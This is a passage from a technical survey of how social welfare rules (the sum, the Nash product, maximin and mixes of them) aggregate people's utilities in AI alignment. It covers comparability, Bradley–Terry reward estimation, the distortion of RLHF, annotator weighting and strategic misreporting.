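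In the table, the third party likes C best and A least, so reporting utilities ten times too large helps it under the utilitarian rule and hurts it under the egalitarian rule. Moulin shows that, in general, a party gains by exaggerating its scale under the utilitarian rule and by understating it under the egalitarian rule. Changing the scale doesn't affect the outcome under the Nash rule, but a party can gain under both the Nash and egalitarian rules by claiming a higher zero point for its utility.

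### Knowing only who is worse off

If a designer can tell who is worse off but not by how much, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto, independence, continuity and anonymity must rank outcomes by the utility at one fixed position in the order from worst-off to best-off. The move from C to B shows why. It lowers the lowest utility from 4 to 3, but raises the middle one from 4 to 5 and the highest from 4 to 9. Applying the same rescaling to everyone's utilities can make the fall arbitrarily large or small relative to the rises, so no rule using only this information can weigh them against each other.

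Hall and colleagues point out that a rule could just as well be based on the median or the best-off person as on the worst-off, and either would select A here. Maximin follows only if we add an equity condition such as Hammond's. An engineer who uses maximin because the sizes of gains are unknown has therefore also made a moral assumption.

Moulin derives leximin by requiring strict Pareto instead of continuity. In his example, three people divide six objects, two each, and all rank the fifteen possible pairs in the same order. Leximin identifies the best division from that ranking, without utility numbers. But this works only if the same pair would leave each of the three equally well off, which doesn't follow from their shared ranking.

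### Knowing only who gains more

If we can compare gains and losses but not levels, weak Pareto, independence and continuity lead to a weighted sum. The weights cannot be negative or all zero, and anonymity makes them equal. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this one doesn't involve lotteries. The proof for two parties is short:

1. Take two lists with the same total, such as (9, 5) and (4, 10). Subtract 4 from the first party's utilities and 5 from the second's. This rescaling carries no information, and it turns the lists into (5, 0) and (0, 5).
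2. By anonymity these tie, so the original lists tie as well.
3. A list with a higher total, such as (10, 6), is better for both parties than (9, 5). By weak Pareto it ranks above (9, 5), and so above (4, 10).

Maximin fails this test because it ranks (9, 5) above (4, 10) but ranks (5, 0) and (0, 5) equally.

Adding up utilities uses options besides the two being ranked for measurement, even though independence prevents them from affecting the ranking directly. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains why. Suppose Ann gains more from choosing x over y than Bob loses, and also more than Carl loses. Her gain may still be smaller than their combined loss. To find out, we can look for a third option, z, that Bob prefers to y by exactly as much as Carl loses. The difference between z and x for Bob then equals the two losses combined, and we can compare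 it with Ann's gain. Roberts proves that if we also forbid using other options for measurement, the only non-dictatorial rule left adds up two people's utilities and ignores everyone else's.

### Comparing nothing

When no comparison between people's utilities is meaningful, cardinal utilities are no more useful than rankings. The third party's utilities for A and B are 1 and 3, but changing the zero and unit of the scale can turn them into 0 and 1,000, or 0 and 0.001. A third option would show how large the difference is relative to the party's other preferences, but independence rules out using it, so the aggregation can depend only on which of the two options each person prefers.

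Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies. With at least three options, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and ranks the options consistently whatever people prefer, is a dictatorship, meaning that it always follows one person's strict preferences. Majority voting can produce an inconsistent ranking. If three people rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Sen proved in 1970 that replacing rankings with cardinal utilities doesn't avoid Arrow's result. Anonymity rules out dictatorships, so no rule satisfies all of these conditions.

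Shilov and colleagues describe a way out, which they call partial independence. The ranking of x and y may also depend on people's utilities at one fixed benchmark, an outcome that is worse for everyone than the options under consideration. If dᵢ is party i's utility at the benchmark, then the ratio

(uᵢ(x) − dᵢ) / (uᵢ(y) − dᵢ)

stays the same however we change that party's zero and unit. The permitted rules multiply everyone's gains over the benchmark, with each gain raised to a fixed power. Anonymity makes the powers equal, which gives the Nash rule. Without anonymity, the powers can reflect entitlements, such as farmers' water rights. The theorem doesn't say which benchmark to use.

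### Comparing everything

Full comparability allows far more rules than the other levels. If ū is the average utility, they all have the form

W = ū + g(u₁ − ū, u₂ − ū, …, uₙ − ū)

where multiplying all the differences by a positive number multiplies g by the same number, and W must respect weak Pareto. One example is the mix of average and minimum from the first section, in which g is γ times the lowest difference. This rule selects A when γ is below 0.4, B when it is between 0.4 and 0.625, and C when it is higher. Having the most information therefore leaves the most room for moral choice.

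Even this level excludes some plausible views. Roberts shows that a rule that ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally must also rank (10, 10) equally with (9, 12) and (6, 18), because only the scale of the differences changes. The rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as gaps widen. It also cannot treat inequality among the poor differently from inequality among the rich, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility must not change the ranking.

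The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a further result, which Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978. It adds strict Pareto, anonymity, separability and a minimal equity condition, under which the best-off person doesn't always get their way. Only leximin and the sum satisfy all the conditions, which don't determine how the sum breaks ties. Power means with other values of p fail because their rankings depend on where zero is on the utility scale. At p = −1, for instance, the choice switches from B to A when we add 10 to everyone's utility.

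Those power means require a fifth level of comparability, at which the only rescaling that preserves the information in the utilities is multiplying everyone's by the same number. They need a common unit and a zero that means the same thing for everyone, whereas the Nash rule needs a zero for each party but no common unit. Choosing p = ½ as a compromise between the sum and the product therefore requires more information than using either one.

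### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

When no common scale is available, designers often construct one by giving each party's worst option a 0 and its best option a 1.

| Option | Scaled utilities | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | **2.00** | 0 |
| B | (0.83, 0.17, 0.67) | 1.67 | **0.17** |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |

The sum still selects A, but the minimum now selects B, because A and C each leave somebody with their worst option. Multiplying the third party's original utilities by ten, or adding ten to them, no longer has any effect.

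Adding up the scaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They mainly weakened the independence axiom to let the strength of people's preferences matter, since strength can be judged only by comparison with other options. Karni and Weymark (2024) derived the same rule by adding to Harsanyi's axioms.

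However, the totals, like the rescaled costs in the first section, can depend on an option nobody would choose. Suppose we add a fourth option with utilities (0, 0, 1). B and C are better for everyone, and A is better for two parties and no worse for the third. But the new option widens the first two parties' ranges from 6 to 10, so each unit they gain now counts for less. The totals become 2.00 for A, 2.07 for B and 1.80 for C, and the choice switches to B. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore manipulate the result by adding an option like this one.

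Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, reply that supposedly irrelevant options can carry important information. In an example from the economist David Pearce, option x gives four kindergarten children 1,001 toys each and lets a fifth die of an illness. Option y gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. Four of the five children prefer x. We can see how little the four would lose under y only by comparing that loss with a worse outcome, such as their own deaths, even if nobody is proposing that outcome.

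Peitler and Schlag relax Arrow's framework in two ways, both of which lead to relative utilitarianism. The first lets the ranking depend on which options are available, and scales each person's utilities over those options. The second lets the ranking depend on preferences about unavailable options, and scales utilities over every option possible in the setting. In both versions, adding an option can change how the others rank only if its utility for someone falls outside that person's existing range.

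The kindergarten example is a strong argument against the first version. If x and y are the only options, each child assigns 0 to the worse one and 1 to the better one. Option x then wins by 4 to 1, so four children get one more toy each and the fifth dies. The second version can avoid this. If death is worth 0 to each child, 1,001 toys or a cure is worth 1, and 1,000 toys are worth 0.999, then y wins by 4.996 to 4. But someone has to decide which unavailable options count. A language model's possible replies range from good advice to dangerous nonsense, and there is no obvious limit on which of them to include.

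### Two reference points instead of one

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divided a prize ⅔ to ⅓ in an earlier example, also rescales utilities but then maximises the lowest one. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, apply it to households with solar panels. Their rule chooses the option with the largest value of

min over all parties of (uᵢ − uᵢ⁰) / (uᵢᵐᵃˣ − uᵢ⁰)

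Here uᵢ⁰ is what party i gets under a fallback, and uᵢᵐᵃˣ is the most it could get under any option. With a fallback of zero, these fractions are (1, 1, 0.25) for A, (0.9, 0.5, 0.75) for B and (0.4, 0.4, 1) for C, so the rule selects B.

The second reference point ensures that a party never ends up worse off when new possibilities raise the most it could get and leave everyone else's maximum unchanged. The Nash rule does not guarantee this. Matt and colleagues value the guarantee because a household should not lose grid access by buying better panels.

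However, a party can also benefit from an option that the rule would never choose. Suppose a fourth option, with utilities (0, 25, 0), is available alongside A, B and C. The second party's maximum rises from 10 to 25, so it now gets 0.4 of its maximum under A and 0.2 under B. The rule now selects A, and the second party gets 10 instead of 5.

Choosing reference points also means deciding what each party is entitled to. Suppose one household can generate 10 kilowatts and uses 2, another can generate 5 and uses 3, and the grid can take only 5 kilowatts of exports.

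| Fallback | Maximum | First household generates | Second household generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | all it can generate | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Its own consumption | all it can generate | 6 | 4 |
| Its own consumption | own consumption plus an equal export allowance | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, the second household exports the full 2 kilowatts it can spare. Matt and colleagues show that all three schemes already exist in the engineering literature and are the same rule with different reference points.

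### Fact or moral decision

In 1951 Arrow sided with Robbins, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts. Whether they were right depends partly on what utility measures. If it measures pleasure, comparisons are hard to support because people can experience only their own. Resources such as income are much easier to compare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If utility measures the satisfaction of preferences, we might treat everyone as equally well off when they get what they most want, which is a reason to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1. But that would count someone who is content only with luxuries as badly off without them, and someone who has learned to expect very little as well off.

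Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a factual basis in a shared unit. If an extra dollar always adds exactly 1 to everyone's utility, we can measure Ann's gain and Bob's loss in dollars. Caradonna and Raines extend this idea to any kind of change that adds equal amounts to everyone's utility from any starting point. For lotteries over sums of money, more than one such unit exists:

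- Moving a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best is one possible unit. Adding up utilities in this unit gives relative utilitarianism.
- Other fixed shifts of probability that everyone welcomes give Harsanyi's weighted sums, and the weights depend on the shift.
- Raising the probability of every prize except the worst by the same percentage gives the Nash rule, because equal percentage gains add equal amounts to a logarithm.

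When people's preferences are varied enough, these units and their combinations are the only ones possible. This narrows the choice considerably, but people's preferences don't determine which unit to use, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing one takes further economic or moral argument. No shared unit exists if, at some outcome, no change would benefit everyone, as is usual when people divide a fixed amount of something they all want.

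Hall and colleagues advise engineers to choose a rule based on what they know. In the solar example, each household's loss is θᵢ times the energy it holds back, where θᵢ is how much a unit matters to that household. An operator who knows every θᵢ can add up the losses. If the θᵢ differ and are unknown, Hall and colleagues recommend the Nash rule.

This advice seems hasty because it treats missing information as meaningless, and Roberts insists that the two are different. If the θᵢ are real but unknown, a utilitarian can estimate them and minimise the expected total loss. When only rankings are available, Roberts suggests giving each person's worst option 0 points, the next 1, and so on, then adding up the points (the Borda rule). This gives A 4 points, B 3 and C 2. There is still a practical case for the Nash rule, since households have a reason to exaggerate θᵢ and an operator may be unable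 to defend its estimates in public. But that argument is about incentives and accountability, and the theorems don't establish it.

Shilov and colleagues accept that the level of comparability can be a deliberate political decision. For example, planners can compare commuters' travel delays on the grounds that everyone has 24 hours in a day, or refuse to compare them on the grounds that commuters chose different lives. Treating comparability as a decision makes sense when the dispute is about whose claims should count equally, but it is less convincing when one person's loss is obviously much larger than another's. In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, we can be confident that Nero gained less than all the other Romans lost, even without an exact scale.

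Sen developed this idea into a theory of partial comparability, in which one option ranks above another only if its total is higher on every scale we consider reasonable. In the three-option example, A has the largest sum as long as no party's unit is worth three or more times another's. A designer who is confident that the units differ by less than this can choose A on utilitarian grounds without knowing exactly how they compare.

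## How AI systems obtain utilities, and what errors do to each rule

Designers need data to be confident about how different people's units of utility compare, and most AI systems have only people's choices between pairs of options. Errors in the utilities estimated from those choices can distort the result of one aggregation rule without affecting another's. Before estimating any utilities, a designer has to decide whose to estimate.

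### Who counts as a party

Suppose a traffic system treats drivers and residents as two parties. Plan X gives drivers a utility of 9 and residents 4, and plan Y gives drivers 5 and residents 7. The city then divides the residents into an eastern and a western district and counts each district as a party.

| Parties | Plan X | Plan Y | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, residents | (9, 4) | (5, 7) | X | X | Y |
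| Drivers, east, west (districts alike) | (9, 4, 4) | (5, 7, 7) | Y | Y | Y |
| Drivers, east, west (districts differ under Y) | (9, 4, 4) | (5, 11, 3) | Y | Y | X |

In the second row nobody's situation has changed, but the sum and the product both switch to Y because the residents now count twice. Giving each district a weight of one half, as a multiplier in the sum or an exponent in the product, restores X. The split doesn't affect maximin as long as the two districts have the same utilities. But if the residents' 7 under plan Y was an average of 11 and 3, the split reveals a worse-off group and maximin switches to X. A designer who uses maximin therefore needs to worry less about the number of groups and more about whether a group's average hides worse-off members.

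Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given, and say that weighting everyone equally is a normative choice. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, let the developer give some people extra weight. For instance, an educational assistant designed for guided practice might favour users who like to be led by questions over users who want brief answers. They prove that, if only one allocation has the highest minimum, a power mean with a low enough p selects it with or without the extra weights. Weights are therefore a poor way to protect a group under a rule close to maximin.

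### Turning comparisons into utilities

Developers usually convert choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each option a reward r, and assumes that a person picks a over b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When the rewards are equal, the chance of picking *a* is 50%. It rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 99% with a gap of 4.6. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

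The formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding 5 to all of Ann's rewards changes none of the predictions, and no number of comparisons can determine her zero point. The size of a gap is also ambiguous. If Ann picks a over b 88% of the time and Bob does so 73% of the time, the model gives Ann twice Bob's gap. She may care twice as much, or she may have read the answers more carefully. If she picks a every time, the best-fitting gap grows without limit, however trivial her preference.

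The table shows how these errors affect a system's choice between replies X and Y for two parties. The numbers are gains over the previous model's reply, and bold marks a choice that an error has changed.

| Estimated gains | X | Y | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.5) | X | X | Y |
| First party answers less consistently | (0.5, 1) | (0.3, 1.5) | **Y** | X | **X** |
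| First party's gains all 1 too high | (3, 1) | (2.2, 1.5) | X | **Y** | Y |
| First party's gains all 1 too low | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.5) | X | X | **X** |

In the second row, the first party picks X over the previous reply 62% of the time instead of 88%. This carelessness reduces the party's influence under the utilitarian rule but gives it priority under maximin, because it now looks worse off. Errors in the zero point, shown in the last two rows, distort the results of the product and maximin rules but not the sum.

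The missing zero is easier to supply than the missing scale. If the reference point is a reply that annotators have compared with the others, the Bradley–Terry model gives each party's gain over it, which is all the Nash rule needs. The Nash rule therefore suits comparison data best, provided the designer can defend the choice of reply.

A reference point can also be too high. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) measures each shopper's gain relative to what they would get on average if products were handed out at random. In one example, three shoppers compete for three products and all like the third product least. Whoever receives it falls below their own average, so the Nash product is zero for all six possible assignments and can't rank them.

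### What pooling hides

In the earlier example, half the population values three replies at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. This example shows what a developer can lose by fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons. The first half chooses the first reply over the middle one 62% of the time, and the second half does so 38% of the time, so the pooled rate is 50%. The pooled rate is also 50% for the other two pairs. A reward model fitted to the pooled data rates all three replies equally, and chance may then decide which one the system gives.

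That makes no difference to a utilitarian, but the Nash and egalitarian rules both favour the middle reply, and the pooled rewards no longer contain the information that would identify it. Zhong and colleagues therefore keep a record of which party made each comparison and proceed as follows:

1. Estimate a separate reward function for each party. Each function is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and reply, and the parties' weights are built from a few shared patterns, so one party's data help to estimate another's rewards.
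2. Around each party's estimate, mark out the set of reward functions that remain plausible given the data.
3. Score each policy by its welfare under the least favourable plausible rewards.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The third step makes the method pessimistic. It stops the system from choosing a policy whose apparent merit rests on a few lucky comparisons.

Suppose there are n comparisons from each of M parties, d features and r shared patterns. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best by at most a constant times

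C × √((r² + (d r² log d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n)

where C measures how well the data cover the best policy's replies for the party with the worst coverage. One poorly sampled party can therefore weaken the guarantee for everyone. The bound is the same for all three rules, from which Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule mainly affects the social goal and not the difficulty of learning.

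They also tested the Nash version in a simulation with 24 parties in three equal clusters. Its shortfall shrank with more data. Models trained on pooled data kept a substantial shortfall even when every party had equal total weight in the pool, so unequal amounts of data couldn't explain the failure. The simulation assumed honest answers and known party labels, which can rarely be guaranteed in real data sets.

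The equal bounds also depend on a constant that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward. The constant keeps rewards positive, as the Nash product requires, and away from zero, where a small error in one party's reward can change the product by a large proportion. It doesn't affect the predicted comparisons, so the data can't determine it, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies.

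Suppose that, in their example, the middle reply is worth 0.4 to each half instead of ½. If we add 0.5 to every reward, the product is 0.75 for the first reply and 0.81 for the middle one. If we add 1, the products are 2 and 1.96, and the middle reply loses. A large constant makes the Nash rule behave more like the utilitarian rule, as a distant reference point did earlier. Adding the same constant for everyone doesn't affect maximin, but it assumes that the parties' zeros already match.

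### How much average utility pooled training loses

Pooling people's preferences into a single reward model can fall short of the utilitarian goal of maximizing average utility, even though the model seems to average those preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

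Users in this setup have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies each utility gap by a number β. The higher β is, the more consistently people pick the answer they value more. At β = 4.6, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose 19% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group picks A 99% of the time. The second group picks the alternative 61% of the time, although its preference is only a tenth as strong. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, just as the other answers do against each other. The data therefore can't show that A is better, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08. This happens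 because the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve gives weak preferences too much weight. A preference one-tenth as strong moves a user's choices 11 percentage points away from an even split, when a proportional response would be 5 points.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with two other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model, but in their analysis it is equivalent to RLHF. Nash learning from human feedback searches for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted mix. Developers also usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, and this limit matters a great deal.

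| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about β/2 | about β/2 |

These approximations hold for large β. At β = 4.6, the exact guarantee for Nash learning from human feedback is 2.34, the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. The corresponding upper bound for RLHF without the limit is about 5.5.

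An example with three answers shows how the limit hurts RLHF. Suppose 95% of users value answer C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 5% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. A has an average utility of 0.21 and B has 0.05, and A beats B in about 70% of direct comparisons. But if C appears in the data a hundred times as often as A or B, the reward model learns about A and B mainly from how they do against C. B wins 5.9% of its comparisons with C and A wins 5.1%, so the reward model rates B above A. This does no harm if the language model can answer C. If its original version almost never answers C and it must stay close to that version, RLHF steers it towards B, which gives users about a quarter of the utility of A.

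Nash learning from human feedback shares only a name with the Nash rule. When 70 people wanted answer X and 30 wanted Y, the Nash rule gave X 70% of the time. Without the limit, Nash learning from human feedback always gives X, because X wins most comparisons against Y. Its guarantee concerns average utility, which Gölz and colleagues say must be high to serve a varied population but is not sufficient.

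All these bounds are worst cases, so they don't establish how much utility current language models lose. They also assume that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same β. These assumptions make utilities comparable between people, which choices alone cannot do. Under them, the bounds give even a utilitarian a reason to record who made each comparison. Enough repeated comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which option has the highest total utility.

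### The labelling pool as an electorate

Pooled training also sets the parties' weights without anyone choosing them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same effect on people's average welfare as a lottery that, for each question, picks a random annotator from those who labelled it and follows that person's choice. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the questions in training are as varied as those in use.

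Whoever recruits the annotators and sets their workloads in effect decides how much weight each group's preferences get. Suppose 70 annotators always prefer X and 30 always prefer Y. If all of them label equally often, the model gives X 70% of the time. If each supporter of X labels three comparisons and each supporter of Y labels seven, both groups supply 210 labels and the model gives each answer half the time.

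The 70% here matches the Nash rule's split between X and Y, but the two no longer match once a third option is added. When a compromise worth 0.6 to everyone was available, the Nash rule chose it 75% of the time, while a lottery that follows each annotator's favourite never chooses it.

The result also applies only to a model that gives answers at the rates it learned. If a developer then trains the model to maximise the learned reward, as in the RLHF that Gölz and colleagues analyse, and doesn't limit how much training can change it, the model will always answer X.

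The two studies nevertheless agree that more consistent annotators can make the problem worse. In Gölz and colleagues' bounds, the guaranteed share of the best average utility shrinks as annotators become more consistent (higher β). Wojtowicz and colleagues' lottery takes no account of strength of preference when annotators always choose their favourite, because such data reveal strength only through occasional inconsistency.

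### A normalisation inside an average

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows how a routine calculation can introduce a choice of scale. In the study, 26 people from academic communities compared pairs of results that a heart allocation policy might achieve. Each result combined six measures, such as life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. An algorithm estimated how much weight each participant gave to each measure after an average of about 40 questions.

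Comparisons determine only the ratios between one person's weights, so Zilberstein and colleagues rescaled each participant's six weights to sum to 1 and averaged them across participants. The average weights were 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for waiting-list survival and 0.04 for the distance that hearts travel. In simulations, a policy optimised for these averages achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

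The study switches between weights that sum to 1 and weights whose squares sum to 1. It correctly treats the two scales as equivalent for an individual, but they can give different results when several people's weights are averaged. Suppose Ann cares only about the first of two measures and Bob cares about both equally. If each person's weights sum to 1, they are (1, 0) for Ann and (0.5, 0.5) for Bob, and on average the first measure counts three times as much as the second. If the squares sum to 1, Bob's weights become (0.71, 0.71), and the first measure counts only 2.4 times as much. A policy that improves the first measure by 0.10 and worsens the second by 0.27 is then a net improvement under the first scale and a net loss under the second.

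Making each participant's weights sum to 1 is equivalent to the 0-to-1 scaling in the previous section, because each participant's utility then runs from 0, when all six measures are at their worst, to 1, when all are at their best. This gives participants equal influence, which is reasonable when they are judging a public policy and have no personal stake to report. But the utilities being added are observers' opinions, not the welfare of the patients on the waiting list. Patients who are hard to match for biological reasons count only through a measure that participants gave an average weight of 0.10. The standard deviation was 0.16, so participants disagreed widely about this weight. Zilberstein and colleagues describe averaging as one of many possible ways to combine the weights. The 95% and 66% figures also depend on averaging, since both were calculated by scoring the policies with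 the averaged weights.

### Exaggerated and misleading reports

People who know how a system works can also produce these errors on purpose. Moulin points out that parties gain by exaggerating their scale under the utilitarian rule and understating it under maximin. Here they can do so by answering more consistently to raise their estimated scale, or less consistently to lower it. In the earlier table of replies X and Y, the first party can get X under maximin by choosing its preferred replies only slightly more often than chance. The second party can get Y under the utilitarian rule by picking X over the previous reply 88% of the time instead of 73%, and Y over the previous reply 95% of the time instead of 82%, which doubles its estimated gains and gives Y the larger sum.

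Rescaling the reports prevents some manipulation, but not all. Aldridge studies a system that matches buyers with products according to how much each buyer says they value features such as price or battery life. Without rescaling, doubling every number in one buyer's report can change who gets what, even though the buyer's stated preferences are the same. Dividing each report by its length prevents this. But the system still reduces each buyer to a single score and matches high-scoring buyers with high-scoring products, so a buyer can gain by misstating the balance between features. In Aldridge's example, a buyer who answers truthfully receives a product worth 6.04 to them. If the same buyer shifts their stated weights towards the second feature, their score falls and they receive a product worth 6.38.

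Such misreports are not hard to find. In a simulation with ten AI shopping agents, Aldridge tried 200,000 random reports for one agent. The best report moved that agent's user from 9.6 below the reference point to 24.1 above it. Software that shops on someone's behalf could run the same search.

Pluralistic training methods have the same weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed in 2025 that annotators can gain by misreporting under several of them, including the pessimistic method described above, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. The remedy Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fits a separate model to each annotator and takes a median of the results. This leaves annotators little to gain by lying, because someone who is already above the median can't raise it by moving further up.

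A lottery over annotators also removes the incentive to lie, since a false answer matters only when the lottery picks the person who gave it, and then it produces a result that person likes less. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF shares this property when annotators are perfectly consistent. However, the lottery counts strong preferences no more than weak ones. If a few people would suffer badly from something that most people slightly prefer, the lottery usually follows the majority, and in the worst case it achieves almost none of the possible total welfare. But in the four sets of real preferences they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language-model replies, the lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best total.

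### Noise, privacy and small groups

Random measurement error affects the three rules very differently, even when nobody is lying. Suppose 20 groups all have a true utility of 0.5, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.1. The average of the estimates will be close to 0.5 and their geometric mean close to 0.49, but the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.31. A system that maximises the minimum will then prioritise the group whose utility was most underestimated. This will often be a small group, because small samples produce the largest errors.

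Pessimism makes this worse for maximin. Judging each party by its least favourable plausible rewards lowers the scores of parties with little data, so maximin may prioritise a group because it has little data rather than because the system serves it badly. Collecting more data from that group would be better.

Differential privacy deliberately adds enough noise to hide the biggest change that one person's data could cause. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare score between 0 and 1. Changing one score can move the average by at most 0.001, but it can move the minimum by as much as 1. It can move the geometric mean by as much as 1 too, since a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Adding noise directly to the result would therefore take about 1,000 times as much noise for the Nash and egalitarian measures as for the average. If noise is added to each person's score instead, at least one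 of the 1,000 noisy scores is likely to reach zero under every option, and the product can then no longer distinguish between the options.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* shows how well the sum can work under these conditions. An agency has enough money to help a fixed number of people, and the aid raises each recipient's welfare by the same amount, up to a maximum of 1. To keep the scores private, the agency calculates a noisy cut-off and tells each person only whether they qualify. As the population grows, the welfare lost to privacy becomes negligible relative to the total. The paper finds that whether the agency should target individuals or whole districts depends much more on the budget, the cost of data and the amount of inequality than on the level of privacy. These results are good evidence that the sum is a practical objective, but they don't show that it is fair.

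A common way to limit the effect of very low values is to add a constant or set a floor. Aldridge counts every gain below 0.01 as 0.01, and Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to utilities that lie between 0 and 1. These adjustments also weaken the protection the rule is meant to give people with low utilities. With p = −5, which Ding and colleagues use in one setting, a small gain to someone at 0.6 counts 11.4 times as much as the same gain to someone at 0.9. After adding 0.5 to both utilities, the ratio falls to 4.3.

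Ding and colleagues mainly propose reducing the errors themselves. Developers increasingly use AI models to predict which answer a person would prefer, and the predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. Given a budget for asking real people, the method repeatedly picks the question whose answer would most improve a welfare function. The "utility" in that function is how accurate each person's preference labels are, not how well off the person is. When p is below 1, the method gives priority to people whose preferences the AI models predict poorly.

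Ding and colleagues trained models to predict the preferences of four collections of simulated people, using true labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI-predicted labels for the rest. With extra weight on a chosen group and on poorly represented people, this method closed 75% to 86% of the average performance gap between training only on AI-predicted labels and training only on true ones.

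## Rules between the three, and ways to avoid comparing utilities

The sum, the product and the minimum each have serious faults, so some researchers use none of them unchanged. They mix two rules, work only from people's rankings, give different groups different outputs, or prepare several policies and leave the choice until later.

### Extra weight for the worst-off

The simplest compromise is the mix of average and lowest utility from the first section, where γ is the weight on the lowest. *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings* (Bossert and Kamaga, 2018) derives it from axioms. Four conditions, including continuity and the Pigou–Dalton principle, imply that only the average and the minimum matter. Full comparability then requires the same trade-off between them at every level and for gaps of every size, which only a fixed mix satisfies. For example,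 if a designer thinks an average of 8 with a minimum of 3 is exactly as good as everyone having 5, a rise of 3 in the average must always make up for a fall of 2 in the minimum, so γ = 0.6.

This rule ranks (1, 2, 12) and (1, 7, 7) equally, because both have an average of 5 and a minimum of 1. The generalised Gini function can distinguish them. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies them by weights that never increase, and adds the results. Weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 give 3.17 for the first list and 4 for the second. Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives maximin. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains systems to maximise this function, notes that economists devised it to study income inequality.

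Because the weights depend on people's places in the order, someone with nothing at stake can affect the decision. Suppose two parties face a choice between (2, 18) and (6, 11), and a third party's utility is the same under both options. With the same three weights, the function ranks (2, 18) higher if the third party has 20, and (6, 11) higher if the third party has 0.

Like the earlier rules, the function can be applied before or after chance is resolved. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to expected returns, on the grounds that maximising the function's expected value cannot guarantee fairness. But applying it before chance is resolved can favour an option that turns out worse whichever way the coin lands, as happened with the Nash rule and maximin in options E and F.

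A deeper difficulty is how to weigh many small gains against one large loss. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, examines two principles that both sound modest. One is that a large gain for a badly-off person outweighs tiny losses to any number of well-off people. The other is that large gains for some fixed number of people outweigh a tiny loss to one person. Suppose a gain of 10 for one badly-off person outweighs a loss of 1 for each well-off person, and a gain of 5 for each of three people outweighs a loss of 1 for one person. Start with 6 people at 10 and 198 people at 100:

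1. Raise each of the six by 10 in turn, each time taking 1 from all 198. Under the first principle, no step makes things worse. The six are now at 20 and the 198 are at 94.
2. Take 1 from one of the six and give 5 to three of the 198. Do this eleven times for each of the six, choosing three new people every time. Under the second principle, no step makes things worse. The six are now at 9 and the 198 are at 99.

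Everyone is worse off than at the start, which contradicts weak Pareto. Sakamoto shows that a designer can avoid the contradiction by requiring large gains for a fixed proportion of the population instead of a fixed number. But if the ranking also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, it must sometimes change when we duplicate the whole population.

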